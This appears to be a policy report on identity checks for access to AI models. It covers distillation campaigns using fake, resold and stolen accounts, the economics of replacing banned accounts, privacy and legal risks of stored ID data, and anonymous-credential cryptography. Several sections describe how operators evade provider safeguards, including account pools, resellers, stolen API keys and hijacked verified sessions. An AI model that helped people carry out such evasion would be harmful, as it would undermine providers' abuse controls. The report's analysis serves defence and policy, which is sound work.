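Trends are hard to read from detected cases, as the figures for Alibaba show. According to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic wrote to two US senators on 10 June that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If the 151 million in the later report includes all of these, the total grew by about 122 million in the following eight weeks, or more than 2 million a day. The published totals fit two explanations, that the campaign's daily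 rate more than tripled after Anthropic complained about it or that Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

Bans slowed these operations only briefly. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. In May, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that provided Claude to virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator returned within days and was using consumer subscriptions under new names within weeks.

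These later campaigns overlapped with Anthropic's ID checks. Anthropic says its systems can require proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. It does not say how many accounts in these campaigns were asked for proof, or how many passed. Outsiders could use those two numbers to calculate a pass rate for suspected accounts, which would be more useful than another count of banned accounts.

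### The replies from China

None of the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February of distilling Claude had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment in June.

The Chinese government has replied more fully. In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It also argued that they amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that some independent researchers also thought the evidence on Kimi K3 was lacking.

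The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI then published a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names StepFun and five of the seven companies in Anthropic's September report. China's commerce ministry again called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

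Some of the advisory's details are questionable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. It also claims that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the June export order, the public could use Fable 5 for less than three weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have added the data late in training, but it had little time to do so.

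Whether someone evaded Anthropic's checks does not depend on how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. In its July statement, the ministry defends distillation as a technique and does not mention fake accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in blaming its competitors and uses these cases to argue for export controls, so its attributions to particular laboratories would benefit from outside review. Even if it has blamed the wrong laboratory in some cases, somebody was running the accounts.

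### Resold access

A reseller lets other people use an account, so even a perfect check at sign-up gives the provider no information about those users. Anthropic found one account serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The NSA, CISA and the FBI also describe Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

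The agencies advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. These signals should work well against heavy users. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 3,500 accounts held nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or more than 800 each. The signals would work less well against Moonshot's ten-day operation, in which 5,380 accounts passed on almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's own customers. That is fewer than six requests per account per day, which is normal for one person. To detect this kind of operation, a provider has to find what the accounts have in common, such as payment details, timing or the wording of requests.

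According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Identity checks on SenseTime's staff could not have prevented this, because they did not need accounts to get the records.

### Borrowed and bought accounts

Someone can also pass a check honestly and then sell or lend the account, while the provider assumes that the same person is still using it. A sudden change of device, language, location or type of work can reveal the handover. The provider can then ask for a new selfie, which the new user can't supply without the original holder's help.

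Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that tricked people into completing a real identity check and then took over the verified session. The group also opened accounts in bulk on exchanges and online marketplaces, got them through automated identity verification and stored them for later use. Anthropic does not report how many of the group's attempts failed.

The price of verified accounts can show how hard a check is to beat, even when nobody knows how often it is evaded. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, Thomas, Iatskiv, Bursztein and colleagues (2014) bought 4,695 Google accounts that sellers had verified by phone. Over ten months the market price fell by 30–40% as sellers found cheaper phone numbers, until Google penalised the phone companies whose numbers sellers abused most. An AI company could track the price of its own verified accounts. A rise after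 it changed a check would suggest that the change had worked. Phone numbers are much easier to obtain in bulk than willing people with passports, so the prices of phone-verified accounts are a poor guide to the prices of passport-verified ones.

Advertised prices can also mislead, because a seller may not provide the model it advertises. Anthropic found another group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their login details.

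### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals a login or an access key (the code that lets a company's software use a model) gets past any identity checks the owner has already passed. The original check worked, but the provider later failed to confirm who was using the account. The owner also pays for the thief's use, and investigators who trace the activity reach the owner first.

Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. In another case, criminals took a company's key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If that key had expired after seven days, as Anthropic's cyber programme now requires, they would have lost access at least two weeks sooner unless they could steal its replacement.

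The signs of theft are an unexpected bill, requests from an unfamiliar network and work that doesn't fit the customer's business. The activist mixed his own requests with the owner's normal traffic, which makes the extra charges harder to notice. Customers can often recognise work that isn't theirs more easily than the provider can.

### Forged documents and faces

Forgers try to fool the document check or the liveness check directly. The Homeland Security tests remain better evidence of how often forgery works than anything in the distillation cases.

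Banks have far more experience of identity fraud, but their published figures don't show how often checks are evaded either. FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* (2024) analysed the reports that American financial institutions filed in 2021. About 1.6 million of them, or 42%, involved identity. Of these, 69% involved impersonation, 18% involved compromised credentials, and 13% involved attackers exploiting weak verification. These figures cover only the suspicious activity that banks noticed and reported, so they don't show how many false applications banks received or accepted.

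In November 2024 FinCEN warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often altered or AI-generated identity documents. It did not report how often the deepfakes succeeded. Reports may have risen partly because banks learned what to look for.

Forgers who work in bulk tend to reuse parts of their forgeries. For example, the same background may appear behind several supposedly different applicants. A provider can catch these repeats only if it keeps some record of earlier applications, including the ones it refused.

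### Front companies

A front company's documents can all be genuine. The check fails because it doesn't identify who owns or controls the company.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had probably set up the service to collect users' conversations with American models for training.

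Checking the company register would not have uncovered this unless the register showed the real owner. A provider may learn more by comparing what the company does with what it said it would do. A small consultancy that sends millions of requests is suspicious, as is a supposedly independent company that shares servers or staff with a banned one.

### What it costs to replace a banned account

Since evaders replace the accounts they lose, a provider can try to make replacement expensive. Suppose a verified account costs $50 on the black market and lasts ten days before the provider closes it. Someone who wants to keep 1,000 accounts running has to spend $5,000 a day on 100 replacements. In general, the daily cost is the number of accounts times the price of each, divided by their average life in days.

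| Average life of an account | New accounts needed per day | Daily cost at $50 each | People needed per year if each can verify only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33 | $1,667 | About 12,200 |
| 10 days | 100 | $5,000 | 36,500 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | $50,000 | 365,000 |

Cutting an account's average life from ten days to one raises the daily cost as much as making each account ten times as expensive. Shortening account life is probably easier for a provider, because it controls its own monitoring but has only indirect influence on black-market prices.

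The last column shows why limits on accounts per person matter. Without a limit, the same people can verify again every time the provider closes an account, and the reseller may never need more than 1,000 of them. Under OpenAI's original rule, which let each ID verify one organisation every 90 days, a reseller losing 100 accounts a day could continue indefinitely with 9,000 people. Under its current rule of one verification per person, the reseller would run out of those people after 90 days and have to find more. The price of an account would probably rise as willing sellers became scarce. At $200 an account, the reseller would pay $20,000 a day in the ten-day case.

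This limit works only if the provider can recognise someone who comes back. It can do so by comparing document numbers or faces, or by using a one-per-person tag (explained in a later section). The limit usually applies to one company at a time, so a person who has sold a Claude account can still sell a ChatGPT account.

These sums may still be small for a large company. If Alibaba's 3,500 accounts had cost $50 each and lasted ten days, replacing them would have cost $17,500 a day, or about 0.6 cents for each of its 3 million daily exchanges. If faster bans had cut the accounts' life to one day, the cost would have been about 6 cents per exchange. With accounts still lasting ten days, a cap of 100 exchanges a day on new accounts would have raised the cost to 5 cents, but it would also frustrate honest customers who start with a big project.

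The drawback of closing accounts sooner is that the provider has to act on less evidence. A service might have 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. If an early warning system caught 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, it would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and about 49,900 honest ones. Automatic bans would lock out more than two honest customers for every evader. This is a good reason to ask flagged users for ID instead of banning them immediately, although some evaders will pass the check and some honest users will leave rather than send a passport.

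Providers can also reduce the value of what evaders get. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, so that copied answers are less useful for training. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable 5's hacking skills because the model's safeguards kept spoiling the answers. It switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because it judged their safeguards weaker.

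Replacement costs matter much less to someone who needs only one account. A criminal who wants help with a single attack pays $50 once and may finish long before the ten days are up. The criminal may also avoid accounts altogether by downloading an open-weight model.

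## What happens to the identity data?

People who evade an identity check usually give a false or borrowed name. Most of the genuine passport scans come from people who followed the rules, so they face most of the privacy risk. They rarely know who holds their scan or when it will be deleted.

### From upload to deletion

When Anthropic asks a Claude user for ID, the photographs go to Persona, which runs the check. Anthropic doesn't copy the passport image or selfie to its own systems, but its staff can open them on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. In European legal terms, Anthropic is the "data controller", meaning it decides what the data is for and how long to keep it. A user who wants her scan deleted should therefore ask Anthropic, even though Persona has it.

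Anthropic promises in its privacy policy to keep personal data only as long as reasonably necessary, but it has published no time limit for ID images, selfies or face templates, according to CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users*. Persona sets a maximum of three years for any customer's data on its platform, and OpenAI has chosen one year, according to emails from Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, that the pseudonymous security researcher vmfunc (2026) published in *the watchers, pt. 2*. Song also said that Persona deletes most data immediately after a check, including data from age checks.

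OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* allows the company to keep personal data for longer than usual if it bans the account or receives a subpoena. Keeping a banned user's data helps OpenAI recognise them if they come back, but the exception also covers people banned by mistake.

Persona's own use of the data is harder to establish because versions of Anthropic's help page differ. Under one version, Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Under another, "fraud prevention partners" may use it for verification and fraud prevention, but only Persona is named. Both versions rule out training Claude on the data.

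Anthropic says it chose Persona partly for its privacy controls and that the contract limits what Persona may do. Song says Persona makes no money from the identity data and regards it as a liability. Using an outside vendor also keeps passport images off the servers that hold conversations. But Persona also checks users for OpenAI, Roblox and LinkedIn, so one serious break-in could expose customers of all these companies.

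Anthropic says it will disclose verification data outside this group only when valid legal process requires it. OpenAI allows itself more discretion and may share personal data with authorities, "industry peers" or others if it decides that a user has broken its terms. It may also transfer the data to a successor in a bankruptcy or sale. American police can generally get a subscriber's name with a subpoena, but OpenAI requires a warrant approved by a judge before it discloses conversations. A passport image doesn't fit neatly into either category. vmfunc asked Song what legal process would give police access to the records of people who fail a screening, and he did not answer.

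### A name next to the prompts

A thief can use a stolen passport scan to open accounts in the owner's name. If he also steals the owner's conversations with an AI, which may describe an illness or an affair, he can blackmail the owner. Without the scan, he may not be able to tell whose conversations they are.

Persona normally holds the scan and the AI company holds the conversations, with an account record connecting them. A hacker who gets into one system doesn't automatically get into the other. This separation doesn't protect users from a court that orders both companies to hand over what they have, or from the AI company itself. The market research firm Forrester regards the connection as a benefit to the provider. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* describes the need to match real people to dangerous prompts that get past the safeguards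 as one likely motive, and its *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that tracking users' activity will become easier.

A passport adds fairly little identifying information for a paying customer, whose bank card already leads to a name. It adds much more for someone with a free account and a throwaway email address.

Police usually start with a suspect and ask for his conversations, but they can also start with a prompt and ask who typed it. In October 2025 Forbes reported the first known federal warrant of the second kind for ChatGPT. Homeland Security agents were looking for the administrator of a child abuse site, who had told an undercover agent about two harmless prompts he had used. The agents asked OpenAI for the account holder's details and received some data, although they had largely identified their suspect by other means. If every account had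 a verified name, such searches would succeed more often, but they would also expose more innocent people whenever several users had typed something similar.

A court order also overrides a company's deletion policy. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI had to keep saving new conversations until September. The users were not parties to the case and could do little about the order.

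### The IDs from Discord's age appeals

In September 2025 an attacker got into the customer-service system of Discord, a chat platform. The attacker used the login of an employee at an outside vendor, according to teiss' *5CA denies involvement in Discord data breach*. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reported that the government ID photos of about 70,000 users may have leaked. The attacker could also see names, email addresses, IP addresses, the last four digits of some credit cards and messages to support staff.

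Rumours soon spread that more than two million photos had been taken. A Discord spokesperson said that this number was false and part of an attempt to extort money, according to *Discord warns 70,000 users their ID images may have been accessed*. Discord blamed its vendor, 5CA. Stahie (2025) reports in *Discord Data Breach* that 5CA denied its systems had been hacked and said it did not handle government IDs for Discord. Discord has not published how many people had submitted an ID, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of them the leak affected.

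The photos came from people appealing a decision about their age. Many were presumably adults whom an automated check had wrongly refused. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Discord had routed these uploads through its general support ticket system (*Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*, 2026). Discord has since moved them to specialist vendors.

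An age check that stores nothing can therefore still lead to a large collection of passports through its appeals. If software wrongly refused 1% of 100 million adults, and half of them appealed with an ID, the provider or its vendor would receive 500,000 documents. ChatGPT's age prediction and Anthropic's checks on flagged accounts similarly require the people whom the software misjudges to reveal the most. Quick deletion is especially important for these documents. If a company decides each appeal within a day and then deletes the image, a breach could expose only one day's documents, rather than the year's worth it could expose if the company kept them for a year.

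### The exposed Persona code

On 16 February 2026 vmfunc and two other researchers announced that they had found 2,456 files of Persona's source code on a public web server. Discord had been testing Persona in Britain, and the researchers had been looking for a way round its age check. The files held code for Persona's "front end", the part that runs in a user's browser, and contained no passports, selfies or other personal data.

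The story spread quickly, and much of what people repeated went beyond the files.

| Subject | What the researchers documented | What they or others inferred | Persona's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to government | Forms for filing suspicious activity reports with US and Canadian agencies | Persona sends users' data to those agencies | Only financial firms use the forms, with their own credentials; no OpenAI data goes to the agencies through Persona |
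| OpenAI | A web address containing "openai-watchlistdb", in operation since November 2023 | OpenAI built a watchlist of all its users | The service compares names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, and stores nothing |
| 269 checks | Code for 269 types of check, including comparison of selfies with photos of politicians | Every user goes through all of them | The checks are a menu, and no customer uses them all |
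| "Onyx" | A server with this name on a Persona domain for government work | A possible link to Fivecast ONYX, a surveillance tool that US immigration authorities bought | An engineer named it after a Pokémon |

L33tz's *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web* reported the researchers' claim about an OpenAI watchlist of all users. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users’ crypto addresses with federal agencies* spread the allegation about government reports. The code can't support either claim because all Persona's customers share the same front end, so a feature in it may be one that only banks use. vmfunc thought this explanation was plausible and had found no reference to immigration enforcement in the code.

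According to *Post-incident review* (2026) by Harris, Persona's security director, an engineer set up the server on 4 February to test a new design and left readable code on it. Persona learned of the researchers' post at 5:10 pm on 16 February and took the server offline 24 minutes later. Harris argues that the leak revealed little, because anyone who uses Persona downloads the same code in compressed form. He concedes that Persona had no clear policy on such files. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) reports that Persona said the server was isolated from its live systems.

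These replies are plausible, but most of them rest on Persona's word. vmfunc could check the certificates that dated the OpenAI service to 2023, but could not inspect the service itself. Song had left nine of the researchers' 18 questions unanswered when the emails were published. One was whether people know that Persona may compare their selfies with pictures of public figures. Song says Persona makes this comparison only if the customer has chosen the feature, the person has consented and their other details already match. OpenAI does not appear to have published a response to the findings.

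The false inferences also led strangers to threaten Persona employees named in the researchers' first post, some of them recent graduates. In response, vmfunc removed the names.

Even Discord's short trial produced differing accounts of deletion. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Discord promised to delete ID documents quickly, in most cases immediately after the check. According to an archived help page for British users, Persona might keep their information for up to seven days. Song said that Persona had deleted everything at once. All three statements could be true if seven days was only a maximum, but a user would have had trouble finding out what had happened to her passport data.

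### Sanctions screening

OpenAI screens its users through Persona and has said so publicly. In a customer testimonial on Persona's website, Jake Brill, a product lead at OpenAI, says the company checks new sign-ups against international sanctions lists. Persona says it screens millions of people a month for OpenAI, across 225 countries and territories. OpenAI considered asking everyone for government ID but thought it excessive.

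This screening doesn't need a passport scan, because it uses details people give at sign-up. They probably expect OpenAI to use their birthday to check their age, not to compare it with a list of sanctioned people. vmfunc also objects that the service began about 18 months before OpenAI told users about any identity checks.

The screening is fast but not very precise. More than 99% of users clear it automatically. Across all Persona's customers, according to Song, over 99% of matches with watchlists and lists of politically prominent people are false. If 1% of a million new users matched a list and 99% of those matches were false, 9,900 innocent people would face a further check for OpenAI to find 100 true matches. Because 20 entries on the lists cause more than 40% of the false matches, people who share a name with one of those entries are likely to be falsely matched at many companies.

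### Police requests, referrals and shared lists

Police can obtain chatbot records. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users at the end of that year, so the requests were rare, though they have probably become more common since. Police can also find conversations on a suspect's devices. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in New York that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, even though he had used them to prepare for talks with his lawyers. Rakoff noted that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to the authorities.

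Companies also report users without waiting for a request. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, which passes the reports to police. OpenAI sent about 75,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024. Since August 2025, it has also said it may alert police when its reviewers see an imminent threat of serious violence against others.

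In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over violent conversations. It considered telling the police but did not, because it decided that the threat did not meet its standard for doing so. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later disclosed that the killer had opened a second account after the ban, and it promised to refer more cases to the police. An identity check that recognised returning users might have caught the second account, but it would not have changed the earlier decision not to tell the police, which depended on how OpenAI's staff interpreted the conversations.

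There is less evidence that AI companies share lists of banned people. OpenAI's terms permit disclosure to industry peers, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was giving other laboratories technical indicators of distillation, which can be internet addresses or patterns of requests. No AI company appears to have disclosed a shared blacklist of named individuals. Such a list would make bans harder to evade, since a person banned from Claude could no longer move to ChatGPT. But a person banned by mistake would also lose access to every company that used the list, and none of them might take responsibility for correcting the error.

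No public case appears to show an AI company or Persona giving police a passport scan or face template that it collected for access to a model. This is weak reassurance, because passport checks on chatbots are recent and courts can forbid companies from revealing a request for data. But the fear of routine reporting to the government is currently based on what the terms and the software would allow.

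### Do people hold back?

Fear of being watched can change what people read, even when their reading is lawful. In a 2016 study, Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. Views fell by about 20%, and their rising trend turned into a decline. The study measured the effect of publicity about surveillance, not of an ID check, and Wikipedia's readers did not have to give their names.

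In South Korea, a closer comparison, large websites had to verify the identity of people who posted comments from 2007. Daegon Cho studied postings from the period and found that participation fell at first but recovered, while abusive comments became less common. So identification seems to have improved behaviour without permanently silencing most users, but a count of comments can't show whether people avoided particular subjects. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of a Korean portal and social network, and the next year the Constitutional Court struck the law down. The court found little evidence of a public benefit and noted that users had moved to foreign sites.

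Chatbot users may be more sensitive than either group. Many people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, whereas a comment is meant for strangers. An undocumented immigrant with a legal question and an employee deciding whether to report her boss both have a good reason to stay anonymous. Ofcom's surveys of pornography users found that most of those who refused a check worried about their data. No published study seems to have measured whether people change their prompts after showing an AI company their passport. Providers could measure this fairly easily by comparing the subjects users raise before and after a check.

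Some deterrence is intentional, because an ID check that made nobody hesitate would not discourage criminals. The burden on lawful users is smallest when a provider asks for ID only before unusual and dangerous uses, since few people then have to choose between keeping their privacy and asking an ordinary question.

### People without the right document

The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. University of Maryland researchers estimated in 2024 that even in the United States, about 2.6 million adult citizens had no government photo ID and nearly 21 million had no current driving licence. OpenAI refuses expired cards and temporary paper licences, so someone waiting for a replacement may have no accepted ID for a few weeks.

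OpenAI accepts ID only from countries and territories on its list. It does accept residence permits and US employment authorisation cards, which helps some migrants whose passports have expired. People who can't verify keep their existing access but can't use new models that require a check.

A user can pass the identity check and still be refused access. In the forum post *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer says Persona confirmed their identity in August 2025 but OpenAI still refused access without explanation. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens. A weakness of having one company judge the document and another decide on access is that the user may not know which one to ask.

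People whose documents are in order can still be excluded because of their nationality, as foreigners were under the June 2026 order. The researchers who examined Persona's code also found Ukraine blocked alongside countries under US sanctions, although the United States has sanctioned only the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies. vmfunc thought OpenAI might have chosen this, but neither OpenAI nor Persona has explained it. Blocking the whole country is simpler than blocking only the occupied regions, but it also excludes millions of people the sanctions were not meant to affect.

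### European data protection and American face-scan law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle known as data minimisation, and to delete the data when they no longer need it. In February 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that age checks must be "the least intrusive possible", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*. A company that demands a full passport scan to check that someone is over 18 would have to explain why a less revealing method was not enough.

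The GDPR also requires companies to tell people how long they will keep data, or at least how they will decide. European regulators say in their guidance that a general promise to keep data as long as necessary is not enough. If Anthropic offers European users nothing more specific for their passports and selfies, it seems vulnerable. A published limit, such as OpenAI's one year, is easier to defend, though the company would still have to justify the length. As PPC Land notes, stricter rules apply to biometric data, and Anthropic's policy leaves users to work out whether their face template legally counts as biometric data. Under the GDPR, a face template generally counts when a company uses it to confirm who someone is.

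The United States has no general equivalent, but Illinois has a strict law on face scans. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to explain in writing why it wants a scan and how long it will keep the scan, and to get written consent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, penalties run from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, and Facebook settled a class action for $650 million in 2021. Since 2024, a person can generally recover only once for repeated scans by the same company, but a company that scanned 100,000 Illinois residents without valid consent could still owe at least $100 million.

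Verification companies have already faced such suits. In 2022 a federal judge allowed one to proceed against Onfido, which compared selfies with ID photos for an online marketplace, despite Onfido's argument that the law did not cover information taken from photographs. The Illinois law also requires a company to destroy a scan when it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Persona's three-year maximum matches the outer limit, but keeping a face template that long would still break the law if the template had served its purpose on the day of the check.

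### Would an American ID requirement survive in court?

The First Amendment restricts governments, so it doesn't prevent Anthropic or OpenAI from asking for a passport on their own initiative. A law that forced them to ask could be challenged under it. The most important recent precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025.

A Texas law required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a state may keep such material from children and that this power includes requiring proof of age. He reasoned that adults have a right to see the material but not to avoid an age check, so the law burdened them only incidentally. The court therefore applied "intermediate scrutiny", which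 requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for "strict scrutiny", which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

A government defending an ID law for AI could argue that showing a document is now a familiar and modest burden, and that the Supreme Court upheld record-keeping rules for banks in 1974. It could also point out that courts often defer to Congress on national security, as the Supreme Court did in January 2025 when it upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale or closure. It could add that renting a system that writes working exploits is closer to buying explosives than to reading a book. Judges have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in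 Florida declined to hold that they were.

Opponents could reply that *Paxton* depends on the special position of children. Texas could check ages because minors have no right to the material its law covered. Adults have a right to almost everything people ask chatbots about, from tax advice to political argument, so the state may not exclude any comparable group from all of it. An age check can also be anonymous in principle, whereas an ID law would require users to give their names.

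Older precedents would also support them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the court struck down a law that made people send a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices thought many people would be afraid to ask. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the court protected the right to publish anonymous political leaflets. A user who has to identify herself before asking a chatbot about communism, or before drafting a leaflet with it, could rely on both. Lower courts have not read *Paxton* as approving every check. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked Texas's age-check law for app stores, comparing it to a law requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door, and Texas appealed.

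Opponents have the better argument against a law that covers every chatbot, because it would burden an enormous amount of harmless speech and the government would have to explain why safety classifiers were not enough. A law that required ID only for access to specific dangerous capabilities, such as advanced help with hacking or pathogens, would be much easier to defend, especially if it limited how long companies could keep the documents. A nationality test would also burden people who have First Amendment rights. The Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside the United States have no such rights, but foreigners living in the country generally do, and so do the Americans who would have to prove that they were not foreign.

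## Can a user prove eligibility without giving a name?

A user can prove she is eligible without giving her name if an organization, called the issuer, has already checked her documents. The issuer can give her an anonymous credential, which she can use to prove a fact about herself to an AI company. In the best designs, the company and the issuer could not identify her even by comparing their records. The cryptography is the most reliable part of these systems, and most of their problems come from phones, issuers and people who lend their credentials.

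### Signing a message without reading it

An issuer vouches for data by adding a digital signature, made with a private key, that anyone can check with the matching public key. Ordinary signatures can identify people, because the issuer can keep a copy of each one and recognise it later. In 1982 the American computer scientist David Chaum proposed the blind signature, which an issuer makes without seeing the data. It works like signing an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the slip inside.

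As an example with small numbers, suppose an issuer uses RSA, a common signature scheme, with a public modulus of 3233, a public exponent of 17 and a private exponent of 2753. Every result is the remainder after division by 3233, written "mod 3233". The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power 2753. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power 17, which gives back the original number.

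Ana, a security researcher, has shown the issuer that she is over 18. Her phone now needs the issuer's signature on a random serial number, 65.

1. The phone picks a secret blinding factor, 7, and computes 65 × 7¹⁷ mod 3233 = 2034. It sends only 2034 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs this number and returns 2034²⁷⁵³ mod 3233 = 883.
3. The phone divides 883 by 7. In this arithmetic, that means multiplying by 462, because 7 × 462 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 588.
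4. Ana gives a website the numbers 65 and 588. The website computes 588¹⁷ mod 3233 = 65 and accepts the signature.

This works because signing undoes raising a number to the 17th power. The issuer's signature on 65 × 7¹⁷ is 7 times its signature on 65, so the phone only has to divide by 7.

The issuer has seen 2034 and 883, while the website has seen 65 and 588. Comparing records doesn't let them link the token to Ana, because other tokens fit the issuer's records equally well. The number 1752, for example, has the valid signature 2. If Ana's phone had started with 1752 and a blinding factor of 2058, it would also have sent 2034 and received 883. For any token the issuer sees later, some blinding factor would connect it to Ana's visit, so the issuer learns nothing from finding one for 65 and 588.

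Numbers this small offer no security, because anyone can factor 3233 into 53 × 61 and calculate the private exponent. Real RSA keys have a modulus of at least 2,048 bits, or more than 600 digits. Real schemes also scramble the serial number before signing it. Otherwise anyone could forge a token by choosing 2 as the signature and computing the matching serial number, 2¹⁷ mod 3233 = 1752.

The issuer can't read what it signs, so it has to use a different key for each claim, for example one for "over 18" and another for "licensed doctor". A dishonest issuer could sign one person's tokens with a special key and recognise her wherever she uses them, so users need a public list of the issuer's keys. Websites store the serial numbers of the tokens they have seen to stop people from using a token twice.

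Some companies already use similar systems. According to Chainbound's *Private API Credits*, the paid search engine Kagi gives its subscribers tokens through a protocol called Privacy Pass, and they can spend these on searches that Kagi can't connect to their accounts.

### Showing one line of an ID

A blind signature suits a token that carries a single fact. The holder of a driving licence, which carries many facts, may want to show only one of them. Showing one fact without revealing the others is called selective disclosure.

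Mobile driving licences use hashes to prove a holder's age without revealing her name. A hash function turns any data into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The issuer attaches a random number to each line of the licence, hashes each line separately and signs the list of hashes. When Ana needs to prove her age, her phone reveals the line "over 18: yes", its random number and the signed list. The website hashes the line with its random number and checks that the result is in the list. Her name and address stay hidden. Without the random numbers, a website could find her birth date by hashing every date in the past century, about 36,500 in all, until one matched.

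But the signed list is the same every time Ana shows it, so two websites could compare copies and realise that they had the same visitor. The issuer could also recognise its own signature. Ana's phone can prevent websites from matching copies by using each signed list only once, but it then needs a supply of lists, and the issuer could still keep copies of them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs from government documents

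A zero-knowledge proof solves this by hiding the signature as well. It is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. Ana's phone can prove that it holds a document with a valid government signature and a birth date more than 18 years ago, without sending the signature or the date.

In the classic form of a zero-knowledge proof, which EFF describes in a critique of age checks, one computer commits to some hidden data and another sends it random challenges. Only a computer with the right data can reliably answer them all. If a computer without the data has a 50% chance of passing each challenge, its chance of passing 40 is about one in a trillion. Modern systems avoid this long exchange by having the user's phone calculate the challenges itself and send everything in one message. The phone can't choose easy challenges because it must calculate them by hashing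 its own commitments.

Google has made zero-knowledge proofs practical for existing IDs. Its Longfellow system works with ECDSA, the type of signature that mobile driving licences already use, so governments don't have to reissue the licences. Longfellow's designers reported that a phone could make a proof in about 1.2 seconds. Google added zero-knowledge age proofs to Google Wallet in 2025 and published the code that July. More than a dozen US states now issue mobile licences, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept them.

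Passports also contain a chip with signed data, including the holder's nationality, and developers have built prototypes that make zero-knowledge proofs from it. The user's face must still be compared with the passport photo. If only the user's phone does this, the issuer has to trust the result, even though the user may have tampered with the software.

### One account and a lasting ban

If a proof reveals only that a user is eligible, a banned user can come back and look like a new one. A one-per-person tag, which cryptographers call a nullifier, prevents this. The user's phone calculates the tag, F(secret, service), from a secret number in the credential and the name of the service. It also makes a zero-knowledge proof that the tag came from the secret in a valid credential.

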